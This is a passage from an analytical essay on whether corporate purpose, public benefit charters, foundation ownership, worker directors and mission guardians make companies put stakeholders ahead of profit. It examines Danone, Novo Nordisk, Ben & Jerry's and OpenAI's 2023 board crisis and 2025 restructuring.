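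These studies assume that a company became more concerned about stakeholders once its state passed a constituency statute, but they do not observe how any company treated its stakeholders. Romito, Vurro and Benassi point out in *The impact of stakeholder orientation on innovation* that this approach cannot show how concern varies from one company to another. Protection from takeovers could also explain the findings. States passed constituency statutes during a wave of hostile takeovers, often alongside other laws that made takeovers harder, and managers who no longer fear a takeover may invest more in research whether or not they care about their staff. Jonathan Karpoff and Michael Wittry warned in 2018 that studies of state takeover laws can go wrong if they ignore the other laws and court rulings that applied to the same companies.

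Both sets of findings could still be right, because they concern different decisions. When a company lets its engineers spend longer on a risky project, the engineers gain security and the shareholders may gain a valuable patent. When a company is sold, protecting the staff usually lowers the price shareholders receive. If a buyer offers $30 a share, or $29 with a guarantee to keep a plant open for five years, an executive with 500,000 shares gives up $500,000 by asking for the guarantee. The other shareholders also lose $1 a share, and they will not benefit from a more loyal workforce because they will have sold their shares.

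So the statutes may have helped stakeholders when shareholders also stood to gain, but done almost nothing for them when shareholders would have had to pay. This is roughly what Bebchuk and Tallarita's theory of incentives predicts, and it doesn't contradict the research on innovation.

### Purpose that pays and purpose that costs

Much of the research on corporate purpose is about whether it is good for profit. Gartenberg, Prat and Serafeim (2019) measured purpose by how strongly employees agreed with statements such as "I'm proud to tell others I work here" and that their work was "not just a job". As Raghunandan and Rajgopal summarize the results, companies whose employees agreed more strongly later had better operating performance and share returns. Gartenberg and her colleagues, however, concluded that purpose on its own was unrelated to performance, and that the link appeared only where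 employees also said that management gave clear direction.

The data come from employees, who know more about daily life in the company than someone reading its website. But the sample includes only companies that took part in a workplace survey, and a third factor, such as good management, could produce both proud employees and good results. The survey also measures meaning and pride, which people can feel at a company that does a lot of harm to outsiders. An employee of an arms maker or an oil company, for example, may be very proud to work there.

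Caroline Flammer's *Does Corporate Social Responsibility Lead to Superior Financial Performance?* (2015) gives better evidence about cause and effect. It compares companies where shareholder proposals on social and environmental matters narrowly passed with companies where they narrowly failed. A company where such a proposal got 51% of the vote probably differs very little from one where it got 49%, so if their results later diverge, the proposal is the likely reason. Flammer found that the companies where proposals narrowly passed had a better stock market reaction and better accounting results afterwards.

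This method is limited to close votes, in which about half the shareholders, many of them investment funds with a duty to seek returns, supported the proposal. A proposal that everyone expected to be very expensive would probably have received far fewer votes and been left out of the comparison. Flammer's result is therefore encouraging about the modest, plausible improvements that shareholders disagree over, but it has little bearing on large sacrifices.

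Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2015), cited by Raghunandan and Rajgopal, found no link between the values that companies advertise on their websites and what the companies are worth. Raghunandan and Rajgopal also cite a 2021 working paper which found that companies that discussed environmental topics in calls with investors later released fewer toxic substances. This second result concerns conduct rather than company value, and it suggests that talk sometimes goes with action. It may help that analysts can ask awkward questions on these calls.

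In *Reflection*, the Harvard Business School economist Rebecca Henderson (2024) concludes from this kind of research that there is no systematic evidence that pursuing social goals reduces financial performance, and that trying to do the right thing often goes with higher returns. If she is right, many companies are missing opportunities to do good at no cost to their shareholders.

If purposeful companies often gave up large amounts of profit, we would expect it to show in their results. It doesn't, so they may earn the money back in other ways, or they may rarely make expensive sacrifices.

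Average returns can't show whether a company puts its purpose ahead of its profit. Suppose two companies each get ten chances to do good. Nine would each raise profit by 10, and the tenth would lower it by 40. The first company takes all ten and gains 50 overall, while the second turns down the tenth and gains 90. In a study, both would count as evidence that doing good is profitable, although only the first ever gave up profit to do it.

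The decisions that matter in an AI race are the rare ones where purpose and profit conflict, such as whether to accept a delay that may hand the market to a rival. Even good evidence that purposeful companies are profitable does not show how a board would make those decisions.

Clear cases of companies giving up profit are hard to find, and the apparent ones can usually be explained another way. Leaving Russia cost many companies money, so Dammann and Lawrence's finding may be the nearest thing to a test of the Roundtable's signatories. But staying would also have angered the public and perhaps driven away staff, and the difference between signatories and other companies was small. CVS, the American pharmacy chain, stopped selling cigarettes in 2014, although they were legal and brought in a lot of revenue. But it was also trying to become a health-care company, and selling cigarettes did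 not help with that.

No study has taken decisions where doing the right thing was known to be expensive and compared what companies with and without a stated purpose chose to do. Such a study would be difficult because companies seldom publish the options they rejected. The closest evidence comes from the sales to private equity firms, where protecting stakeholders would have cost identifiable people money at a known moment. The directors in those sales almost always chose not to protect stakeholders at that cost.

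### Companies with a public benefit in their charters

Public benefit corporations (PBCs) make a firmer promise than the Roundtable's signatories did, because they write it into their charters. There is very little evidence on whether this makes PBCs behave better.

Researchers have looked mainly at whether these companies can raise money. Michael Dorff, James Hicks and Steven Davidoff Solomon (2021), in *The Future or Fancy?*, studied early investment in Delaware PBCs and found that ordinary, profit-seeking venture capital firms were willing to back them. This answered a common fear that the form would scare investors away. But investors may have backed these companies because they expected the form to cost them little, since only large shareholders can enforce the duty it creates. The study did not examine what the companies did with the money.

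Few PBCs have listed their shares, and CNA describes them as a tiny part of the stock market. In 2021, Veeva, which makes software for drug companies, became the first listed company to convert to a PBC. Warby Parker and Lemonade were already PBCs when they listed. Investors have clearly been willing to own such companies, but we can learn little from these examples about what happens when profit and mission conflict, because the benefits in the companies' charters are so closely tied to what they sell. Warby Parker promotes eye health by selling glasses, so it does more for eye health when business is good. Lemonade's charitable giving costs money but also helps it sell insurance.

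There seems to be no good study of whether PBCs pollute less, treat their staff better or turn down more profitable business than similar companies. This is a serious gap, given how much weight AI companies and their supporters put on the PBC form. The companies' own reports are little help, since each company can keep its reports private and picks its own standards.

Raghunandan and Rajgopal's method would be a reasonable place to start, because federal penalties are public and the company doesn't choose how to measure them. But the sample would be small. Suppose there were 20 listed PBCs, and half of all comparable companies committed a violation each year. If PBCs behaved no differently, between 6 and 14 of them would usually have a violation in a given year. If the legal form cut the rate from 50% to 35%, a large improvement, we would expect 7 PBCs with a violation, which we could not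 distinguish from chance.

Researchers could follow the companies for more years, or include private ones, but they would still have to separate the effect of the charter from that of the founder who chose it. A founder who cares about pollution might run a clean company under any charter. Conversions such as Veeva's help a little, because researchers can compare the same company before and after. But companies choose when to convert, and may do it when they were about to change anyway.

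### Danone

The best-known test of a purpose at a large listed company is at Danone, the French food company. France's 2019 law that let companies adopt a *raison d'être* also created a stricter status, the *société à mission*, or company with a mission. It requires a company to write social and environmental objectives into its statutes, have a committee monitor them, and let an independent body check its progress. The last two requirements go further than anything Delaware requires of a PBC. Danone became the first listed company to adopt the status in June 2020, with nearly all of its shareholders' votes in favour. Emmanuel Faber, its chairman and chief executive, told the shareholders that they had toppled a statue of Milton Friedman.

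Danone's board removed Faber nine months later, in March 2021. The pandemic had hurt the company's sales, especially of bottled water, and its shares had done worse than those of rivals such as Nestlé. In November 2020 Faber had announced a reorganization that would cut up to 2,000 jobs, though the company had just promised to look after its employees. Two investment funds, Bluebell Capital and Artisan Partners, had campaigned for new leadership.

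Faber's replacement as Danone's chief executive does not prove that investors won't tolerate corporate purpose, although doubters often cite it as proof. The funds complained about Danone's returns and its management, and Danone kept its mission in its statutes after Faber left. An ordinary food company whose shares had done as badly might well have replaced its chief executive too. But it would be just as wrong to call the mission's survival a success, since keeping a paragraph in the statutes requires almost nothing of the company.

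Paul Polman, who became Unilever's chief executive in 2009, stopped giving investors quarterly forecasts and told those who disliked his long-term approach to put their money elsewhere. According to Henderson, Unilever outperformed both its competitors and the main American stock index during his time there, and he stayed for about ten years. But in 2017, after Kraft Heinz made a takeover bid, even Unilever set a higher target for its profit margin and promised to buy back shares. Polman's purpose was at least as prominent as Faber's, and he had no special legal status to protect it, so the more obvious difference between them is that Polman's shareholders were making money.

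Two companies can't establish a rule, and the two men differed in many other ways, but both cases suggest that a chief executive's freedom to pursue a purpose depends largely on the share price. Danone's new status did not change this, because the committee that monitored its mission could report on whether the company was meeting its objectives but had no say in who ran it. The directors, whom shareholders elected, made that decision.

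## Does it help to change who controls the board?

In some companies, directors are chosen by people other than ordinary investors, such as the trustees of a foundation, the workforce, or independent directors who pick their own successors. If boards favour profit mainly because investors appoint them, as Bebchuk and Tallarita argue, these companies should behave differently.

### Companies that foundations own

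Under foundation ownership, a foundation or trust that has no owners of its own controls a business. Typically the founder gives it the shares. Its trustees usually appoint their own successors, so nobody can buy the foundation or vote them out. The arrangement is common in northern Europe but little known elsewhere. Fried and Reiter discuss three well-known examples:

| Company | Who controls it | Who gets the profits |
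|---|---|---|
| Novo Nordisk | A foundation that appoints most of the directors | The foundation and public shareholders |
| Hershey | A trust with about 80% of the votes | The trust, which supports a school, and public shareholders |
| Bosch | A trust with 93% of the votes | Mostly a charitable foundation, which holds about 94% of the shares but has no control |

A foundation that holds most of the votes largely avoids the amoral drift that Hart and Zingales found in takeovers, because it knows that its own decision determines whether a takeover succeeds.

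A foundation that controls a company's board may still choose profit. Suppose a foundation that pays for medical research has most of the votes and a quarter of the shares in the chemical plant discussed earlier. It would receive $25 million a year from the dirty process and $10 million from the clean one. Switching to the clean process would spare the neighbours $200 million of harm, but the foundation would have $15 million less for research, and its charter may not mention the neighbours.

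According to Fried and Reiter, the only duty of Hershey's trustees is to keep money flowing to the school, and they would breach it by appointing directors who put other aims ahead of profit. In 2002 the trustees tried to sell the company so that the school would not depend on a single business. The share price jumped, but Pennsylvania's elected attorney general objected that a sale would harm the local community and won a court order against it. The trustees then gave up, so any benefit to the town came from the attorney general rather than from them. Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff estimated in 2008 that blocking the sale cost shareholders about $2.7 billion.

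The Novo Nordisk Foundation has broader aims. It must provide a stable basis for the company's business and research, and it supports medical research, hospital work on diabetes, and other scientific, humanitarian and social causes. Fried and Reiter argue that the foundation achieves the first aim just by keeping control of the company, and that it needs steady dividends to fund the others. They cite Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg, who conclude that Novo Nordisk maximizes the value of its cash flows much as its competitors do. That conclusion is a little awkward for Mayer, whose favourite example of corporate purpose is Novo Nordisk.

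### Longer lives and less debt

The best evidence on foundation ownership comes from Denmark. *Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared foundation-owned companies with companies that had other kinds of owners. Foundations were very stable owners. Their companies replaced managers less often, borrowed less, survived longer and scored higher on an index of long-term behaviour in finance, investment and employment.

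Thomsen and colleagues offer an explanation close to Mayer's argument about commitment. A foundation can credibly promise steady employment because its charter obliges it to remain the owner and keep the company in business.

Steen Thomsen has said that industrial foundations live five times longer than other types of companies, according to Copenhagen Business School's *Industrial foundations live forever*. We should be careful with such figures, because founders rarely set up a foundation to own a business that is about to fail. If companies had a 10% chance of closing in each of their first ten years and a 2% chance in each later year, a new company would last about 24 years on average, while one that had survived its first ten years would last another 50. If foundations acquired only companies that had survived their first ten years, those companies would seem to live twice as long as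 new ones even if the foundations did nothing for them.

Survival is also a poor measure of public benefit, since a tobacco company can last for a century. Thomsen and his co-authors disclosed only in a *Corrigendum* (2019) that nine industrial foundations, including Novo Nordisk's, had helped pay for the project. The funding doesn't make the results wrong, but it would be good to see them confirmed by researchers with other funding.

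Thomsen and Caspar Rose found in 2004 that listed Danish companies with foundation owners did about as well as others. Economists might expect such companies to earn poor returns, because trustees cannot keep the profits and nobody can dismiss the trustees for bad results. The finding is reassuring for investors, but it also suggests that these companies were not giving up much profit for the public's sake.

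Events at Novo Nordisk in 2025 are consistent with this. The company had grown quickly by selling Ozempic and Wegovy, its drugs for diabetes and weight loss, but it was losing ground to its American rival Eli Lilly, and its share price had fallen by more than half in about a year. The board replaced the chief executive in May. The company's controlling foundation thought the directors had been too slow to recognize changes in the American market, and it wanted to change the board much more than they would accept. In October the chair, Helge Lund, and six other directors announced that they would leave. Lars Rebien Sørensen, who chaired the foundation and had once run the company, became the company's chair in November.

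The dispute at Novo Nordisk was about sales and competition, and an activist hedge fund might have demanded much the same thing. The foundation could act more easily than a hedge fund because it holds about three-quarters of the votes and did not need to persuade other shareholders. Foundation control may well protect the company's research from impatient investors in ordinary years. But it puts the public ahead of profit only if the foundation's purpose does, and most foundations that own companies need the profits.

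### Workers on the board

Another approach is to let workers elect some of a company's directors. Many European countries require this. In Germany, large companies have an executive board, which runs the business, and a supervisory board, which appoints and monitors the executives. Workers elect a third of the supervisory board in companies with 500 to 2,000 employees. In larger companies they elect half, but shareholders keep a tie-breaking vote.

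Jensen, who objected to giving managers more than one goal, expected worker directors to do great damage. In 1979 he and William Meckling predicted that workers would begin "eating it up", that is, turning the company's assets into pay and benefits. They expected that investors would then refuse to supply capital and the whole country would become poorer.

Companies with worker directors also differ in size and age from companies without them, so it is hard to isolate the directors' effect by comparing the two groups. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) instead compares German stock corporations founded shortly before and after a 1994 reform. Before the reform, even small stock corporations had to give workers a third of the seats on the supervisory board. The reform removed this requirement for companies incorporated after 10 August 1994, unless they grew to 500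 employees, but kept it permanently for older ones.

Companies founded earlier might still differ from later ones for other reasons. To check, Jäger and his two co-authors made the same comparison among limited liability companies founded in the same years, for which the rules did not change.

*Worker Voice and Firm Governance* (Jäger and Schoefer, 2026) reports that the estimated effect of worker directors on wages was close to zero, and that the data rule out a rise of more than about 4%. By comparison, estimates of how much more American union members earn than non-members are typically 10% to 20%. Worker directors did not narrow pay gaps within companies or increase labour's share of revenue either. Jäger and colleagues also found no larger effects in highly profitable industries, where there was more to share out.

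The results of the reform also went against Jensen and Meckling's prediction. Companies with worker directors had, if anything, slightly more capital, and there was no sign that they made lower profits or had more trouble raising money. These findings are reported in *Worker Representation on Company Boards Raises Investment*, a summary by NBER, the American research organization that published the working paper.

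Worker directors have little effect largely because they are in the minority. On a board of nine, three worker directors can win a vote only if at least two of the six shareholder directors join them. Jäger and Schoefer add that many European employers already consult their staff informally, and that unions and labour laws deal with many of the problems worker directors might otherwise take up, so a seat on the board adds little.

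A minority seat may still help pass on information. In 1991, Finland gave workers in companies with at least 150 employees a right to representation and let each company negotiate its form. Jäger and Schoefer report small rises in wages there and larger rises in productivity. They also found that companies did not stay just below the threshold to avoid the law, which suggests that employers did not find it very burdensome.

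The evidence from the German reform comes mainly from smaller companies where workers held a third of the board seats, so it cannot show what a workers' majority would do. The research also measures wages and investment, not harm to outsiders. Workers may object to pollution if they live near the plant, but they also want to keep their jobs. Half the members of Volkswagen's supervisory board represented workers when the company was selling diesel cars that it had rigged to pass emissions tests. The worker directors may not have known about the rigging, but having them on the board did not prevent it.

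### When owners want profit more

Private equity firms have bought many American nursing homes, which lets us see what happens when control moves in the other direction, from ordinary owners to owners with much stronger reasons to make money. Most American nursing homes already had profit-seeking owners, so the comparison is largely between ordinary and unusually strong profit incentives.

Debt is one source of those incentives. Suppose a firm buys a nursing home for $10 million, using $3 million of its investors' money and borrowing the rest. If cost cuts then raise the home's value to $12 million, an owner without debt would gain 20%, but the firm's investors would gain 67% before interest. The firm also expects to sell within a few years, so it has less reason to worry about damage to the home's reputation that will take ten years to develop.

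A nursing home can easily cut care without losing income. A patient with dementia may not be able to report that nobody came at night, and relatives see the home only when they visit. The government often pays for the care, either through Medicare, which covers short stays after hospital for older people, or through Medicaid, which covers long stays for people with little money. If a home removes a nurse from the night shift, it saves the nurse's wages and may still receive the same payments.

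In *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (2024), Atul Gupta, Sabrina Howell and two co-authors used Medicare records of individual patients to compare the same nursing homes before and after private equity firms bought them. This comparison was misleading on its own, because the homes admitted healthier patients after the purchase. Gupta and his colleagues therefore used patients' distance from the homes. People tend to choose a nursing home nearby, so where they live affects their chance of going to one that a private equity firm owns, but should not otherwise affect their chance of dying.

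After this correction, they estimated that private equity ownership raised short-term deaths among Medicare patients by about 11%, or roughly two more deaths per 100 patients if 17 would otherwise have died. Nurse staffing and compliance with care standards also fell. An earlier version of the paper put the total at about 20,000 deaths over twelve years, but that figure extends the estimate to every patient in these homes. Strictly, the estimate applies only to patients whose choice of home depended on distance, and the published version describes harm to "a subset of patients".

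Private equity does not have this effect everywhere. Shai Bernstein and Albert Sheen found in 2016 that restaurants committed fewer health violations after private equity firms bought them. A restaurant that makes its customers ill can lose them quickly, so its owner gains from keeping the kitchen clean. Stronger profit incentives seem to improve qualities that customers can judge and pay for, but endanger other qualities. The safety of an AI system is probably closer to the second kind.

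The nursing-home study also gives some reason to think control matters more than the German results suggest. The private equity firms took over whole companies and changed how those companies spent money, whereas Germany's worker directors got a minority of board seats. But the study doesn't show whether an owner with weaker profit incentives would have done better than the homes' previous owners.

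### Ben & Jerry's and Unilever

Ben & Jerry's tried a bolder arrangement than foundation ownership or worker directors. It gave an investor nearly all the rights of an owner, but people the investor did not choose, called mission guardians, could overrule the investor on the company's social mission.

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's, an ice cream company, in Vermont in 1978. It became known for its progressive politics. By 1999 its share price had fallen by nearly half from its peak, and buyers were interested. Unilever, a consumer goods company, bought it in 2000 for a reported $326 million. To get the deal, Unilever accepted an unusual board, which Fried and Reiter describe in detail.

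Unilever appointed two of the eleven directors, including the chief executive. The other nine, known as Class I directors, chose their own successors, and only a majority of the nine could remove one of them. Unilever controlled finance and operations. The board was responsible for the social mission, the company's charitable giving and the "essential integrity of the brand". It could stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in ways it reasonably considered inconsistent with that integrity.

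For about twenty years the two sides kept their disagreements private. The board supported flavours that promoted progressive causes, and by its own account it persuaded Unilever not to close a factory in Vermont in 2008. At times the directors thought about suing.

The arrangement broke down over Israel. An Israeli businessman, Avi Zinger, had held a licence to make and sell the ice cream there since the late 1980s, and he also sold it in the territories beyond Israel's 1967 borders. Campaigners had pressed the board about those sales for years. In July 2021 the board, chaired by Anuradha Mittal, went against Unilever's wishes and decided not to renew the licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The company's announcement said it would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement", but the chief executive had added those words against the directors' wishes, and the directors publicly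 disowned the statement. Israeli law did not let a company sell in Israel while refusing to sell in the territories, so ending sales in the territories probably meant ending them in Israel too.

At least six American states told their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and New York's fund sold $111 million of its shares. Zinger, a licensee who needed the company's consent to continue, sued, as did some investors and Israeli consumers. In June 2022 Unilever settled with Zinger by giving him permanent ownership of the business in Israel and the territories, including rights to the brand name in Hebrew and Arabic.

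The directors sued Unilever the next month and got some of what they wanted in a settlement that December. Unilever agreed to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers and to give $5 million over two years to human rights and humanitarian groups. Mittal would choose the groups, subject to Unilever's consent. Unilever then rejected the groups she chose. An arbitrator found the first refusal reasonable, and in November 2024 the directors sued again, accusing Unilever of blocking donations and silencing Ben & Jerry's on Gaza.

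Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a separate company, Magnum, in December 2025. Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit Class I directors to nine years, which disqualified Mittal and two others. The rest resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, so only the owner's two appointees remained. The Ben & Jerry's Foundation, a charity, lost its funding from the company and joined the lawsuit, as Marrow reported in *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*. Magnum said that the bylaw changes complied with the merger agreement and that it remained committed to funding the foundation.

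In August 2026 a judge dismissed part of the directors' suit but let several claims about corporate control and money continue (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*). Days later the company appointed three new independent directors and signalled that it would replace the foundation. Cohen says Magnum had no authority to make the appointments, but a company spokeswoman told the Dutch news agency ANP that Magnum was not involved in them (*Oprichter Ben & Jerry's niet blij met nieuwe directeuren ijsmerk*).

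### Can guardians do too much?

Fried and Reiter agree that guardians can do too little for the mission, as most critics expect, but argue that they can also do too much. Investors can't dismiss guardians for wasting money, and no pay scheme can steer them towards such an open-ended goal. That leaves only their own judgment to stop them from taking a costly step that backfires.

Harm to investors does not by itself count as failure in this theory. The possible outcomes look roughly like this:

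| | The mission advances | The mission suffers |
|---|---|---|
| **Investors do well** | No conflict | Guardians do too little |
| **Investors lose** | Guardians work as intended | "Double trouble" |

Fried and Reiter say the Ben & Jerry's case ended badly for both investors and the company's social purpose, since Unilever lost money and the ice cream stayed in Israel for good. They say the same of OpenAI, whose directors dismissed their chief executive in 2023 and had to take him back. Their third example, Anthropic, has avoided this outcome so far, and they suggest this may be because a large enough majority of its investors can remove the guardians of its social purpose.

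The warning about doing too much is useful, and advocates of corporate purpose have paid little attention to it. But the evidence for it is weak. Even if the three companies were a random sample, two failures out of three would give a 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate of about 9% to 99%. Ben & Jerry's also ran for two decades before its failure, which is longer than many companies survive.

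It is also unclear how much the guardians cost Unilever. Fried and Reiter point out that the company lost almost $10 billion of its market value in July 2021, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. But they acknowledge that Unilever published disappointing results at about the same time, and according to the headline of the article they cite, rising commodity prices caused the fall. They also mention the departure of Unilever's chief executive, Alan Jope, but the headline they cite for it refers to a "GSK debacle", Unilever's failed attempt to buy a consumer health business, and to the arrival of an activist investor. The lawsuits and state divestments are much easier to trace to the board's decision.

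Whether the mission suffered depends on what it was. Fried and Reiter say the company's historical mission concerned matters such as sustainable farming and charity, so the decision on Israel fell outside it. The articles describe the mission as "nonpartisan", which supports their view, but also mention eliminating injustices in "local, national and international communities", which gives the directors some support. If the directors wanted to get the ice cream out of the territories, they failed, and Zinger ended up in a stronger position. If they mainly wanted Ben & Jerry's to stop taking part in the sales, they came closer to success.

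Losing the board seems to me a worse setback for the mission than the outcome in Israel, because the directors can no longer defend any of their other causes. The effect on the mission is still not settled, however. In Food Processing's *While Ben Cohen Continues To Fight* (2026), the company cites recent campaigns on voting rights and refugees as proof that its activism continues, while Cohen accuses it of avoiding criticism of the Trump administration.

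Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper, but he does not say which dispute or which side. Although the paper cites court filings from both sides, its judgments on the contested points mostly favour Unilever.

The case also supports a different explanation, that the guardians had too little power for the job. They could refuse to renew a licence, but Unilever still ran the company and could give the business to Zinger without their agreement. If a foundation had held most of the votes, nobody could have bypassed the decision. Fried and Reiter describe these directors as fully insulated from investors, yet the owner removed them by changing the bylaws, and the courts have not yet decided whether it had the right to do so.

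In October 2026, Cohen and Greenfield were discussing a plan to separate Ben & Jerry's from Magnum and give its employees shares, according to Reuters' *Les fondateurs de Ben & Jerry's envisageraient une opération*. Magnum replied that Ben & Jerry's was not for sale.

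## What happened when OpenAI put a mission above its investors?

Ben & Jerry's directors could veto some decisions, but Unilever ran the company and found a way round them. OpenAI's directors had much more legal power. In November 2023 they controlled the whole business, chose their own successors and had no apparent duty except to the mission. They dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but took him back five days later, which suggests that a lack of legal power is not the main reason mission guardians fail.

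### A charity with investors

Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit. Fried and Reiter quote its original goal of benefiting humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". OpenAI relied on donations, including $38 million from Musk, who left the board in 2018. The directors soon decided that donations would not pay for the research they planned.

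In 2019 OpenAI moved its staff and business into a for-profit company that the nonprofit controlled. The company capped investors' returns, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. The cap for the first investors was 100 times what they had put in. The first investors included the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures and a charitable foundation belonging to LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, according to Fortune (2019). Later investors had different caps. Microsoft invested $1 billion and eventually committed up to $13 billion.

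TechCrunch calculated that a $10 million investment would not reach the cap until it had returned $1 billion. If the investment returned $500 million, the investor would keep all of it and the nonprofit would get nothing. If it returned $3 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get $2 billion.

The profit cap also did little to make investors cautious until their returns were close to it. Suppose a risky launch has a 50% chance of tripling the value of a $10 million investment and a 50% chance of destroying it. If the stake has grown to $100 million, the launch would leave the investor with $150 million on average, so she favours it. If the stake has grown to $800 million, the cap means success would pay her only $1 billion instead of $2.4 billion. The launch would then leave her with $500 million on average, less than she already has, so she opposes it.

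Other rules dealt more directly with conflicts between investors' interests and the mission. Only a minority of directors could own a stake in the for-profit company, and only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the two might conflict. OpenAI also warned investors to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation" and told them that the mission took precedence over profit.

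### Five days in November 2023

The board had six members. Altman, Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, worked for OpenAI. The other three were Helen Toner, an AI researcher at Georgetown University, Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive, and Tasha McCauley of the RAND Corporation. On 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders told Altman on a video call that they were removing him. Brockman, who chaired the board but was not on the call, resigned in protest.

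The board said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. The directors, for example, learned of ChatGPT's release only after it happened. According to press reports that Fried and Reiter cite, some directors also thought he was commercializing products too fast, and he had clashed with Toner over her paper criticizing OpenAI's approach to safety.

An ordinary board might also dismiss a chief executive who withheld information from it, so the dismissal is a less clear test of mission against profit than people often assume. The directors' willingness to risk the company itself afterwards was more unusual. When OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told them that they could not have a duty to let the company die, one director replied that its destruction could be consistent with the mission, an answer that a director of an ordinary corporation could not safely have given.

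Microsoft held 49% of the for-profit company but learned of the dismissal only moments before the public did. It publicly supported the interim chief executive, Mira Murati, while privately pressing for Altman's return. Thrive Capital and other investors also pressed for his return. On 19 November the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, former head of the streaming site Twitch, and told staff they stood by their decision to dismiss Altman. Microsoft then announced that Altman, Brockman and colleagues would lead a new AI research team there.

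The next day about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless Altman returned and the board resigned. Murati signed it, and so did Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman three days earlier and now said he regretted it. On 22 November the board gave in. Of the directors who had removed Altman, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

Microsoft's offer made it safe for staff to leave, while their shares gave them a reason to want OpenAI to survive with Altman in charge. The sale of employees' shares in February 2024 could hardly have happened if the company had collapsed three months earlier. Signing also carried little risk, because nobody would have to leave if the board yielded. The letter therefore doesn't prove that 91% of the staff would have left, or that they cared more about money than safety. Some may have trusted Altman more than a board that had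 explained its decision in only a few sentences.

No court or shareholder vote overruled the directors, and they could legally have kept refusing the signatories' demands. But if the signatories had left as they threatened, the nonprofit would have controlled a company of about 70 people while the other 700 did much the same work at Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no say. The threat could therefore have persuaded even a director who cared only about the mission.

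### What the 2025 restructuring changed

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit company into a public benefit corporation (PBC) and remove the cap on profits. The nonprofit would become a large but non-controlling shareholder and run charitable projects in areas such as health care and education. Fried and Reiter report that the Japanese investor SoftBank had made new funding conditional on removing the cap. After talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control after all. It completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025.

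OpenAI explained that the cap had made sense when one company looked likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many strong competitors. This is a little odd, because if competition keeps profits down, a high cap rarely takes anything from investors and they should not mind it much. Their wish to remove it suggests that at least some of them thought they might reach it.

OpenAI's *Our structure* says that when the restructuring closed, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owned 26% of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC. That stake was worth about $130 billion. Microsoft owned roughly 27%, and staff, former staff and other investors owned the remaining 47%.

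Whether this was a good exchange for the Foundation depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. OpenAI has not published the details of the old caps, so suppose that all the investors together could have received at most $1 trillion. Ignoring the nonprofit's small direct stake in the old company, its share would have changed like this:

| Total value of the company | Nonprofit's share with the cap | Foundation's 26% |
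|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The restructure leaves the Foundation better off if OpenAI becomes merely a very valuable company, but much worse off if OpenAI comes to dominate the economy, which is the outcome the profit cap was designed for. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a fair price would have left the nonprofit with more than half the shares, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

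The Foundation also has a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, or about 16.6% a year. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a former OpenAI employee and two advocacy groups, warns that the warrant could lead the Foundation to favour speed when the public would benefit from caution. The Foundation's ordinary shares create similar pressure, since it loses $260 million for every $1 billion that a delay takes off the company's value.

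### Who controls the company now

The Foundation controls the company through special Class N shares, not through its 26% stake. These shares give it the sole right to appoint directors, and it can remove them at any time. The other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Fried and Reiter think this power has little effect, because the Foundation can immediately choose the replacements.

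A bigger weakness is that the Foundation's board, which can dismiss the company's directors, has nearly the same members as the company's board. *Our structure* lists eight Foundation directors, including Altman, and seven of them also sit on the company's board. The exception is Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee and attends the company's board meetings without a vote. A second director has to give up the company seat within a year of the restructuring, by late October 2026.

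The company's charter goes further than Delaware's balancing duty. On safety and security issues, OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The charter also protects them from liability for following this rule. On other matters, the usual balancing applies.

How far the rule reaches depends on what counts as a safety issue. Fried and Reiter expect it to reach widely, since many AI projects raise questions of safety. Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not explicitly covering decisions such as lobbying, where profit and the mission may also conflict. Even a clear breach might go unpunished. The Foundation could sue, since it owns far more than the 2% of shares that Delaware requires for a suit over balancing, but most of its directors would be suing themselves.

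The nonprofit also lost its reserved right over AGI. Under the old structure, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not extend to AGI, so the nonprofit could in principle have decided not to sell AGI at all. Under the new structure, its safety committee could still stop a particular release.

### What the attorneys general can enforce

State attorneys general supervise charities on the public's behalf. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the beneficiaries in this case as "all of humanity". Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California agreed not to object to the restructuring in exchange for commitments that include the Foundation's control of the board and the charter's rule on safety.

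They also kept the Safety and Security Committee inside the Foundation. It can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, and can halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The agreement that OpenAI signed with the California Department of Justice (2025) adds some means of checking up on the company:

- OpenAI must report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.
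- Senior executives must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee twice a year.
- The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change of mission or a reduction in the rights of its special shares. The attorney general can hire experts to review the proposal at the Foundation's expense.

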